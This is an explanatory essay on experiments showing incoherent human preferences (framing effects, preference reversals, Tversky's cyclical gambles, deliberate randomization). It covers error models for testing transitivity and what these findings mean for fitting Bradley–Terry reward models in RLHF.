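# Are incoherent human preferences adaptive or just noisy? Two defenses and what each would leave for AI to learn

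## What do the experiments show, and why does incoherence matter for AI training?

In economics and psychology, a preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A utility function represents a person's preferences by giving each option a number, so that the person chooses the available option with the highest number. Such a function exists only if the preferences are coherent, meaning that one consistent ranking could have produced all the person's choices. Since the 1950s, experimenters have repeatedly found people whose choices are incoherent. This matters for AI because developers train AI systems on human choices, usually with a method that gives each option a single number.

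Coherent preferences must be transitive, so a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) sets out two more requirements, together called invariance. Description invariance means that rewording the same options should not change a person's choice. Procedure invariance means that the method of asking should not change which option a person prefers, so someone who would choose one item over another should also put a higher price on it. For gambles, the standard theory of rational choice is expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

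### Two experiments

The best-known violation of description invariance is the disease problem. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) asked students in classroom questionnaires to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs against it. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under Program C, while under Program D there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. A and C are the same program, as are B and D, but 72% of the first group chose A and 22% of the second chose C.

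Each student saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, a gap of 50 percentage points means that at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman compared this to a mountain traveler who sees the relative height of two peaks change with the vantage point and concludes that some of the impressions must be wrong. They noted that the comparison is imperfect because there is no objective standard, like a mountain's true height, for what a person really prefers.

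Procedure invariance fails in another kind of experiment. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of gambles with nearly the same expected value (the average payout over many plays). In each pair, the P bet offered a high probability of a modest win, and the $ bet offered a lower probability of a large win. One P bet, for example, gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. Its paired $ bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose the bet they would rather play from each pair, worked on something else for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet.

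If both answers reflected a single utility, the chosen bet would also get the higher price. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) later put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. Across all pairs and students, 42.5% of the answers combined a choice of the P bet with a higher price for the $ bet, a pattern called preference reversal. Only 3.1% showed the opposite inconsistency. The students were not indifferent between the bets, since they rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent.

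The students in that experiment were paid for taking part, but nobody played the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran 14 more students one at a time, played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings, asked each question three times and reminded the students of their earlier answers before the last. This time the proportions were 32.1% and 4.8%, though the sample was small. The experimenter then interviewed 11 of the students and pressed them to remove the inconsistency, if necessary by describing a money pump: the experimenter sells the student the $ bet at the student's own high price, takes it back in exchange for the P bet, which the student would rather play, then buys the P bet at the student's own lower price and keeps the difference. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to change anything and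 insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversal to how people process information about the bets. When people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually too little, for the odds and the possible loss. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and give more weight to the probabilities.

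Slovic reports that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a series of experiments in 1979 to discredit the preference-reversal result. They used special incentives and controlled for many possible artifacts, but the reversals persisted. Two later teams eliminated the reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Under those penalties, people may have discovered a preference they had held all along, or they may only have learned a new way to price gambles.

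Slovic also reports a later experiment in which only about 10% of reversals violated transitivity. The rest came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, mostly because people priced the $ bet higher than the sum they would take instead of it in a direct choice.

Two more patterns recur in this literature. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people choose in cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the common-ratio effect, people switch from a safer to a riskier option when an experimenter scales down all the winning probabilities by the same factor. Expected utility theory rules out this switch.

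### How AI training uses preferences

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models, which are AI systems that produce text, on human choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers start with a model already trained on good example answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these marks to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

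The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 0.85 gives about 70%, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists transitive preferences among the model's assumptions, which it says are often violated in practice.

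If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can match their preferences, because the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds for A over B equals r(A) − r(B), so when these logarithms are added around the cycle, the scores cancel and the total must be zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores that reproduce the data exist if and only if the sum around every cycle is zero. If each answer beats the next one around the cycle 70% of the time, each logarithm is about 0.85 and the sum is about 2.5, so no scores can reproduce the data.

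The fitting procedure will still return scores. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually had. A wins 70% of the time against B and 30% against C, so if evaluators compare each pair equally often, A wins half of its comparisons overall. The same is true of B and C. Only equal scores match those totals. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, exactly as it would if the evaluators had flipped coins, and the scores don't reflect the strong, regular pattern in their choices. Equal scores also give the last stage of training no reason to favor any of the three answers.

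Uneven comparisons make the problem worse. Suppose that evaluators compare A with B twice as often as they compare the other pairs, and that all the percentages stay at 70. The best-fitting model then ranks A first and predicts that A beats C about 54% of the time, although people prefer C to A 70% of the time. A ranks first only because evaluators compared A with B more often. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also warns that cycles in RLHF data can bias a language model toward an option that isn't actually better.

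Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the AI on the comparisons without a separate reward model, does not remove the difficulty because it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, as Raheja and Pochhi note. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports a reward model with several dimensions that predicts cyclic preferences, which a single score cannot represent. But this does not settle whether an AI should act on those cycles, because if they come from tired or careless answers, the model has only learned people's mistakes.

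Cycles in training data can arise even when each person's preferences are coherent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the classic example in which a third of the evaluators rank three answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Every evaluator is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. They prove that giving each answer a single score can match the majority's preference on every pair only if there is no such cycle. Disagreement between people is therefore a separate problem, which a defense of individual choice does not solve.

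Failures of invariance damage the training data in ways that are harder to detect. A reward model scores text, so it could give the "200 saved" wording a high score and the "400 die" wording a low one without any contradiction in its numbers, even though both describe the same program. In a preference reversal, the result depends on the question. Developers who asked people to compare the bets would end up scoring the P bet higher, while those who asked for prices would end up scoring the $ bet higher.

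### Constructed preferences and two defenses

Slovic concludes from these experiments that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of retrieving it from a "master list". He holds this view at least for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The wording, the method of asking and the other options on offer then help to form the preference, so an experimenter who tries to measure it also helps produce it. Two defenses of human choice dispute this reading or its consequences.

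According to the noise defense, people have consistent values but express them with error. Noise here means any variation in a person's choices that does not come from a change in what the person values. If the defense is right, an experimenter who accounted for the errors carefully enough would find consistent preferences underneath. Some economists hope to recover such preferences to guide public policy, and *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* borrows the term "preference purification" for the attempt. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of the defense in 1971. They supposed that a student truly prefers the same bet in both tasks but misreports that preference with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the data, the share of true P-bet preferences multiplied by the share of true $-bet preferences had to equal 0.295, 0.315 and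 0.270 in their three experiments. The product of two shares that add up to one cannot exceed 0.25, so this kind of error cannot be the whole explanation, though other kinds may be.

The defense from ecological rationality accepts that choices are incoherent but denies that this is a fault. It holds that a decision rule should be judged by its results in the environment where people use it, and that consistency across laboratory questions is a poor measure of those results. Lichtenstein and Slovic similarly suggested that rough methods of pricing a gamble save effort and may lead to outcomes not much worse than the best ones, as long as the environment is not set up to exploit those methods. Tversky and Kahneman allowed that the effort of looking for other ways to frame a problem can sometimes justify acting on the frame that comes to mind, though they doubted that the effort of thinking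 explains the details of their findings.

### What would count as a learnable target?

Either defense could be right about people and still leave an AI system with little to learn. Human choices offer a learnable target only if three conditions hold. The first is that something stable lies behind the choices. If people build their preferences on the spot, the only stable thing may be the process they use to build them, and a score for each answer does not describe that process.

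The target must also be identifiable, meaning that data someone could realistically collect would determine it uniquely or nearly so. A target can be stable without being identifiable. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* studies evaluators who have a reward in mind but attend to the answers imperfectly and fall back on defaults, such as a preference for familiar formats. Many combinations of reward, attention and default lead to exactly the same choices, so more comparisons of the same kind cannot tell them apart without further assumptions.

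Finally, the target has to be worth serving on the person's behalf. An evaluator who consistently defaults to concise answers can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the fitted scores will then favor concise answers even where the evaluator, on reflection, would judge the longer one better. The difficulty is greater in the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people would wish their preferences not to depend on the frame, so an AI that faithfully reproduced both the 72% and the 22% would be acting on a pattern that most respondents would probably disown. They also thought it far from obvious which of the two answers the respondents should give up.

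## How can a person with consistent values make inconsistent choices through error alone?

The noise defense starts from the fact that people often answer the same question differently when asked again. In the first part of an experiment reported in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017), 80 students answered ten questions about choices between gambles three times each, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats. The students saw no results until the end, so they had learned nothing that could change their minds, yet 90% of them answered at least one question inconsistently.

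If a person's answers to one question can vary, their answers to three related questions can be inconsistent for the same reason. Several models describe how this happens, and they differ in where they put the randomness and so in what counts as the person's true preference.

### A fixed ranking with a constant slip rate

In the simplest model, a person's true preferences form one fixed ranking, and the occasional choice that departs from it is always an error. The probability of an error, called the slip rate e, is the same for every pair of options, and each error is independent of the others.

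Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, and answers three questions: A or B, B or C, and A or C. The answers can form a cycle in two ways. The person can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which takes one slip, on the last question. Or the person can choose B over A, C over B and A over C, which takes slips on the first two questions and none on the last. The probability of seeing a cycle is therefore

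e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

At a slip rate of 0.2, a person with no cyclical preferences would still give cyclical answers for 16% of sets of three options, compared with 25% for someone who answers by flipping coins. Five options contain ten sets of three, so the same person would show 1.6 cycles on average.

Error also makes one cycle more likely than the other. At a slip rate of 0.2, the cycle that needs one slip has a probability of 12.8% and its reverse 3.2%. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), however, some researchers have assumed that error alone would produce both cycles equally often, and have treated an imbalance as evidence of a real cyclical preference.

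A constant slip rate is hard to reconcile with how much people's inconsistency varies from question to question. With a slip rate of 0.2, a person who answers the same question three times will give inconsistent answers 48% of the time (1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³), whatever the question is. In the first part of Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, between 39% and 51% of the students were inconsistent on each of four hard questions, where neither gamble was clearly better. But on questions with an obvious answer, where one gamble was at least as good as the other at every roll of the die, between 0% and 6% were inconsistent.

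### Random utility: more errors on close calls

The random-utility model makes the error rate depend on how close the options are. Each option has a fixed utility v, and at each choice the person compares the two utilities with some random error. The person picks A if v(A) − v(B) plus the error is greater than zero. If the error is as likely to favor A as B, then

P(A over B) = F(v(A) − v(B)),

where F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the utilities are the same. The true preference is the set of utilities. It includes the sizes of the gaps between options as well as their order, because the gaps determine how often the person errs. If F is the logistic curve, this is the Bradley–Terry model, so developers who fit a reward model in the usual way have already adopted a theory of noise.

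Slips in this model also produce cycles. Let A be 0.85 above B, and B 0.85 above C. The person then chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C about 85% of the time. With a fresh error at each question, a cycle appears in about 15% of triads, close to the earlier figure, but the two directions are now equally common at 7.6% each. This is always true in the Bradley–Terry model, because the log odds around any cycle sum to zero. An imbalance between the two directions is therefore evidence against this model of error, but another model of error predicts it.

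In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors become more common near indifference. They asked 103 students in Zurich to choose one gamble from each of 37 pairs, four times per pair, and used their choices on 20 other pairs to estimate a utility function for each student. The closer two gambles were in estimated utility, the less consistently students chose between them. On average, a student was inconsistent on 50% of the hard questions borrowed from Agranov and Ortoleva, 1.5% of the easy ones, and 16% of the 30 new pairs, most of which were of intermediate difficulty.

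The assumption that errors are as likely to favor one option as the other lets an observer conclude that a person who picks A more than half the time values A more. If the errors tend to favor A, the person could pick A most of the time and still value B more.

### Random preference: the ranking itself varies

In the random-preference model, a person has a consistent ranking at each moment and follows it without error, but the ranking changes with mood, information or circumstances. The probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of all the rankings that put A above B. The true preference is then a distribution of rankings. *Testing transitivity of preferences* favors this model and attributes all variation in a person's choices to changing preferences, not mistaken answers.

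Someone who eats lunch at one of three places might rank them A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. These are the rankings of the three groups of evaluators, and they produce the same majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two days out of three. Here the disagreement is within one person over time, and the ranking on any single day has no cycle.

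Someone who answers all three questions on the same day will never produce a cycle. If each question falls on a different day, chosen at random, the answers follow the majority cycle with probability (2/3)³, about 30%, and the reverse cycle with probability (1/3)³, about 4%, so a third of the triads would look cyclical to an experimenter.

This model cannot explain every cycle, however. Any consistent ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so their probabilities can add up to at most 2, a limit called the triangle inequality. The lunch example reaches this limit exactly. If a person chose A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time each, the total would be 2.1, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* reports that, for up to five options, choice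 proportions that satisfy the triangle inequality for every set of three options can always come from some mixture of rankings.

The same paper also reports a theorem from 1960 that makes the models hard to tell apart. Proportions from choices between pairs fit a mixture of rankings exactly when they fit a random-utility model in the broad sense, in which the utilities may vary. Proportions generated by the Bradley–Terry model, for example, could equally come from a person who never errs but whose ranking keeps changing. The difference matters to anyone acting for that person, because the less frequent answers are mistakes to ignore if the person slips, but correct on the days they are given if the ranking changes. In the second case, a helper who always booked the more frequent lunch choice would be wrong a third of the time.

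### Estimating slips from repeated questions

Proportions also don't show each person's pattern of choices. If half of a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half hold the reverse cycle, every proportion is 50%. These proportions satisfy the triangle inequality even though everyone's preferences are cyclical. The true-and-error model avoids this problem because it uses each person's full pattern of answers, with every question asked at least twice.

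Suppose people answer the same question twice, choosing between A and B. A share p truly prefer A, the rest truly prefer B, and everyone slips independently with probability e each time. Whichever option a person prefers, the probability of giving two different answers is 2e(1 − e), so the share of people who switch depends on e and not on p. If 32% switch, and people are right more often than wrong, then e is 0.2. If 62% choose A the first time, then p is 0.7, since 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

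Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applied the idea to data from 100 people who had answered three related questions about each of 11 sets of three gambles, and had done so twice. Three questions with two possible answers each give eight patterns, two of them cyclical, so two rounds give 64 possible combinations. The model estimates the share of people who truly hold each of the eight patterns, along with a separate slip rate for each question. For example, a person whose true pattern matches a given set of answers will give those answers both times with probability

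(1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)²(1 − e₃)².

A person whose true pattern differs from these answers only on the third question will give these answers both times with probability (1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)²e₃². The predicted frequency is the sum of eight such terms, one for each possible true pattern, each weighted by the share of people with that pattern. Because the model allows cyclical patterns to be true preferences, researchers can use it to test transitivity without assuming it.

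The estimated slip rates ranged from about zero to 41%, and they differed within a single set of gambles. In one set, gamble X paid £12, £12 or £2 with equal chances, Y paid £8 for certain, and Z paid £20, £4 or £4. The estimated slip rate was 13% for X against Y, 28% for Y against Z and 8% for Z against X. With 100 people these estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the 28% estimate runs from 11% to 36%.

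The model assumes that a person's true pattern stays the same across the two rounds and that slips are independent, so about as many people should switch into any pattern as out of it. In one set, 33 people switched out of a certain pattern and only 13 switched into it. Participants had ranked the gambles between the rounds, which may have changed some minds. The data deviated significantly from the model in two of the 11 sets.

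Another limit of this model is that it defines a true preference as whatever a person keeps choosing, apart from independent slips. A mistake that a person makes every time would therefore count as a true preference.

### What repetition removes

Independent slips mostly cancel out when a person answers the same question repeatedly. If the slip rate is 0.2, the majority of three answers matches the true preference about 90% of the time, and the majority of nine does so about 98% of the time. Taking the majority of nine answers on each pair would reduce cycles from 16% of triads, the rate with one answer per pair, to about 2%.

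A numerical answer, such as a price, can be written as the true value plus a bias plus a random error. Averaging many answers shrinks the random error toward zero but leaves the bias unchanged. With choices, taking the majority of repeated answers can even increase the error rate. If some feature of a question leads a person to choose the wrong option 60% of the time, the majority of nine answers is wrong about 73% of the time. Someone whose answer to the disease problem depends on whether the text counts lives saved or deaths will probably give much the same answer each time to the same wording, and only the other wording will expose the inconsistency.

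Repeating a question is also less informative when the answers are not independent. If a person remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent, the second answer adds no information, which is why experimenters put other questions in between.

### Preference reversals as pricing errors

Preference reversals are hard to explain as noise because they go mostly in one direction. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 42.5% of the answers were the usual reversal, in which a student chose the P bet but gave the other bet a higher price, and 3.1% were the opposite. Consistent answers add equally to how often the P bet was chosen and how often it was priced higher, so, ties aside, the P bet did 39 points better in choices than in prices. An error theory has to explain that gap. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that errors that flip answers at one fixed rate in each task could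 not produce it.

Pricing errors could cause inconsistent choices if they push the prices of long shots upward. The P bet described earlier gave a 99% chance of $4, so no sensible price exceeds $4. Its expected value is $3.95, so a large error can only make the price too low. The $ bet could win $16 or lose $2, so its price has far more room for error above its expected value of $3.94 than below it.

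Suppose a student always chooses the bet they value more, but 30% of the time prices a bet at random between its worst and best outcomes. If the student values the P bet at $3.80 and the $ bet at $3.50, the $ bet will still get the higher price about 40% of the time. If the values are swapped, the P bet will get the higher price only about 9% of the time. The errors are random, but the resulting reversals mostly go in one direction because each price must fall within the bet's range of outcomes.

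The evidence supports part of this account. To estimate the errors in each task, Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors?*, had people make choices on three occasions and state prices on two others. They attributed a considerable fraction of preference reversals to pricing errors and found that choice errors played only a minor role. They also concluded that people's tendency to give more weight to money amounts when they answer in money could not be the main explanation on its own.

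Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, measured how unsure people were of their answers. Their model of imprecision predicted both the usual reversals and the opposite kind, which apparently nobody had reported before. The opposite kind appears when people state a bet's value as a probability of winning a fixed prize instead of as a sum of money. This is good evidence for the account, since a simple liking for long shots wouldn't explain why the direction of the reversals changes with the unit of the answer.

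Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2021), in *Stochastic choice and preference reversals*, built a model of noisy choice that predicts when prices and choices should disagree, in which direction and by how much. Because noise alone can make the two disagree, they use the model to judge case by case whether a disagreement reveals a bias.

Noise does not explain every reversal. *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (2022) examines people who choose one of two future payments but put a higher immediate cash value on the other. Reversals remained at similar levels after the researchers adjusted for considerable variability and imprecision in the answers.

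Even where the account works, it can explain the choices with consistent values only if one method of asking is biased. In the made-up case, the student values the $ bet at $3.50 but prices it at $4.55 on average, and collecting more prices would not remove the error. An experimenter who accepted this account would have to trust choices over prices.

### People who vary their answers on purpose

All of these models treat variation as something that happens to a person, but Agranov and Ortoleva suspected that some people want it. In another part of their experiment, they asked students the same question three times in a row, after telling them they would. Nobody could have forgotten the question or gained new information, yet 71% of the students gave different answers to at least one question. On hard questions, the first answer took a median of seven seconds and the next two took about two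 seconds each, roughly the time needed to move the mouse.

At the end, the experimenters asked the students why they had varied their answers. Of the 52 who had given different answers to the same question in a row and whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 41 (79%) said they had done it deliberately and none said it was a mistake. Most of those 41 mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk. In the first part of the experiment, 29% of the students had paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose for them.

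Deliberate variation conflicts with expected utility theory. The experimenters paid for one randomly drawn round, so choosing A in one round and B in another amounts to a lottery between A and B. The expected utility of that lottery is an average of the utilities of A and B, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two.

A cautious person who is unsure how to value two gambles, A and B, might still want a lottery between them. Suppose A is worth $5 and B $1 on one view, and the reverse on another. If the person judges each gamble by its worst valuation, both are worth $1. A coin flip between them is worth something between $1 and $5 on either view, so it beats both. In this account, the person's values are stable, and their choices vary because randomizing serves those values.

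The same behavior appeared outside gambles and at higher stakes. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked a single question three times in a row, 34% of 47 students varied their choice between payments today and in two weeks, and 42% of 57 varied their choice between ways of dividing money among three people. Half of 26 students varied their choice between gambles worth ten times as much as those in the main experiment.

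Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize when an experimenter makes the option obvious, but they doubt that this motive explains ordinary inconsistency, where people contradict themselves on questions that are far apart. They note that telling participants about the repeats may lead them to think the experimenter expects varied answers. They also point out that Agranov and Ortoleva's hard questions all had small differences in expected value and the easy ones all had large differences, so ordinary random utility also predicts the contrast between them.

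In a direct test of the link, the 103 students chose the odds for each pair of gambles, A and B, by picking an urn with four balls in any proportion from all A to all B. Each student had already answered the same question four times, so the proportions could match exactly. In the 945 cases where a student picked a mixed urn, the earlier answers had the same proportions only 15% of the time. When 221 participants in a later experiment were offered a coin flip that cost money, they took it 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never took one.

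Other recent studies disagree about how much of the inconsistency is noise. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) tried to distinguish a real taste for mixing from noise and from uncertainty about one's own preferences, and found that less than 15% of observations fitted a real taste for mixing. But in *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) found that neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain the variation in choices, which was related to conflicts between prominent features of the gambles, such as the probabilities of the extreme outcomes.

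Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the original design and recorded the path of each participant's mouse, taking a more curved path as a sign of more conflict between the options. They found inconsistent answers in 84% of people when repeats were far apart and 65% when repeats came in a row. Curvature stayed stable across distant repeats but dropped sharply after the first of several answers in a row, as it would if people made a plan and then carried it out. So the two kinds of variation may have different causes, and a desire to mix in consecutive answers is weak evidence about answers given far apart.

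Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* that people may choose differently over time because they know they cannot make a definitive choice. To measure this in a preference-reversal experiment, they let participants pay a small cost to select a specific option whenever they compared a bet with an alternative.

Majority voting, the usual remedy for noise, gives the wrong answer when a person varies their choices deliberately. If someone picks A five times out of nine and B four times in order to hedge, the majority vote would suggest that they prefer A and chose B in error, when they actually prefer the mixture to either option alone.

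## Do cyclical preferences survive when error is measured?

Cyclical answers do not prove that a person has cyclical preferences, because slips and changing rankings can also produce cycles. Researchers have argued for decades about whether any cycles remain after allowing for error. Much of the argument concerns five gambles that Amos Tversky used in 1969.

### Tversky's gambles

Each gamble pays a prize with some probability and nothing otherwise. From one gamble to the next, the chance of winning rises by 1/24 and the prize falls by 25 cents.

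| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 2 | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 3 | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 4 | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 5 | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky suggested that some people ignore small differences in the chance of winning. They follow a rule called a lexicographic semiorder, choosing the gamble with the better chance if the chances differ by more than some threshold, and otherwise the one with the larger prize.

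Suppose the threshold is 2/24. Gambles 1 and 2 differ by 1/24, so the person ignores the difference and takes gamble 1 for its larger prize. Gambles 2 and 4 differ by 2/24, which is not above the threshold, so the person takes gamble 2. But gambles 1 and 4 differ by 3/24, so the person takes gamble 4 for its better chance of winning. The person therefore prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1. At this threshold, the rule always produces a cycle in five of the ten possible sets of three gambles, without any error.

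To test this, Tversky first gave 18 students a short version of the task. He invited back the eight who usually chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles but the better chance between gambles 1 and 5. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with other questions in between, and played one of their chosen gambles for real at the end of each session. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reprints the choices of three of the eight. One student chose gamble 1 over 2 in 75% of trials, 2 over 3 in 85%, 3 over 4 in 80% and 4 over 5 in 85%, but chose 1 over 5 in only 15%. Tversky concluded that five of the eight had significantly cyclical preferences.

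### Two ways to define transitivity when choices vary

Tversky's test used a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they must also choose A over C at least half the time. The student above breaks this condition, choosing gamble 1 over 2 in 75% of trials and 2 over 4 in 65%, but 1 over 4 in only 45%.

A person with a fixed ranking whose errors favor neither option will always satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, because the better option wins at least half the time. A person whose ranking changes may not. The lunch customer described earlier has a consistent ranking every day but chooses A over B, B over C and C over A on two days out of three. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, therefore argued for testing the triangle inequality, which every mixture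 of consistent rankings satisfies:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1,

where P(A,B) is the probability of choosing A over B. This is the limit of 2 from the last section in another form, since P(C,A) equals 1 − P(A,C).

A person can pass either test and fail the other. The lunch customer scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which satisfies the triangle inequality but not weak stochastic transitivity. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine two academic advisers who show these two patterns when choosing where to meet their students, and conclude that only the second adviser's rationality is open to question.

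### Do changing rankings explain Tversky's data?

Tversky also used the wrong distribution to judge significance. Iverson and Falmagne showed this in 1985 and, using a corrected test, they found a significant violation in only one of his eight students. Ranyard and colleagues later applied more accurate methods and raised the number to three.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the same data against the triangle inequality. Six of the eight students made choices that violated it, but only one did so by significantly more than sampling error would explain, and a second was borderline. The researchers noted that even the one significant violation might be chance, because Tversky had picked the eight from 18 for their apparent tendency to choose in cycles.

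They then ran their own experiment with 18 undergraduates and no screening. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of five gambles: Tversky's gambles with the prizes raised to 2007 prices, cash gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for goods such as movie rentals. Including practice and unrelated questions, each student made 818 choices. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, 36 satisfied every triangle inequality. Only two had statistically significant violations, both from the same student. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would produce about two or three significant results out of 54.

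Their data also show why simply counting cycles is misleading. One student gave cyclical answers on 55 of 200 sets of three gambles, yet the choices still fitted a mixture of consistent rankings. Flipping coins would produce about 50 cycles, so a student who is nearly indifferent between the gambles can choose in cycles often without having cyclical preferences. The student with the significant violations produced only 29 cycles in Tversky's gambles.

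To check that their test could detect real violations, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated data from 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that break the triangle inequality. The test detected 77% of them, so it would probably have detected a large violation. But some cyclical preferences satisfy the inequality, and the simulations did not include them.

### Birnbaum's objections

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but argued that choice frequencies alone cannot settle the question, because a mixture of opposite cycles can satisfy the triangle inequality. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on two thirds of days, and has the reverse cycle on the rest, has the same choice frequencies as the lunch customer, so the triangle inequality cannot distinguish the two.

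The test can also fail someone whose preferences are transitive. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) gives the example of a person who always ranks A above B and B above C, but chooses wrongly 10% of the time between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. This person picks the preferred option 90%, 90% and 70% of the time, the same rates as the adviser whose rationality Regenwetter and colleagues doubted. The person fails the test because their model leaves no room for mistakes.

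Birnbaum also questions the test's assumption that each answer is an independent draw from a fixed mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues put unrelated questions between the repeats to make the answers independent. Birnbaum compared each student's 20 rounds of answers with one another and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, the further apart two rounds were, the less they agreed. If distance made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about four times in 1,000. People's preferences seem to drift during an experiment, so answers given close together are more alike, and repeated choices contain less information than the test assumes.

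Birnbaum also found a student whom the test may have missed. In the version with Tversky's gambles, this student chose gamble 1 over 2 in 90% of trials, 2 over 3 in 85% and 3 over 4 in 80%, but 4 over 1 in 80%. All four answers appeared together in 12 of the 20 rounds. If the answers were independent and came from a mixture of consistent rankings, that pattern would appear in at most 32% of rounds, and even at 32%, the probability of seeing it in 12 or more of 20 rounds would be 0.8%. Birnbaum did not treat this as proof, because there are five ways to choose four gambles out of five, which gave him five chances to find such a pattern.

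### What individual patterns of answers reveal

In his own experiment, Birnbaum applied the true-and-error model to each person separately. Students chose between gambles that paid according to whether a marble drawn from an urn was red, white or blue. One set was a dollar version of three gambles from his earlier reanalysis: X pays $12 on red, $12 on white and $2 on blue; Y always pays $8; and Z pays $20 on red and $4 on white or blue. X pays more than Y on red and white, Y pays more than Z on white and blue, and Z pays more than X on red and blue. Anyone who picks the gamble in each pair that is more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle.

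There were four such sets, and the students answered every question twice in each of 30 short sessions. Birnbaum excluded two students whose answers looked random. Of the remaining 22, seven had significantly cyclical preferences at least part of the time. One of the seven had cyclical preferences an estimated 95% of the time. Another almost always gave cyclical answers to two of the sets, and gave transitive answers to the other two.

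A third student mostly gave transitive answers at first, then repeated one cycle for all four sets in each of the last eight sessions, for a total of 192 consecutive answers. But over the whole experiment, the student's choice frequencies satisfied the triangle inequality in all four sets, because the earlier answers offset the later ones. The frequencies of two more of the seven also satisfied it.

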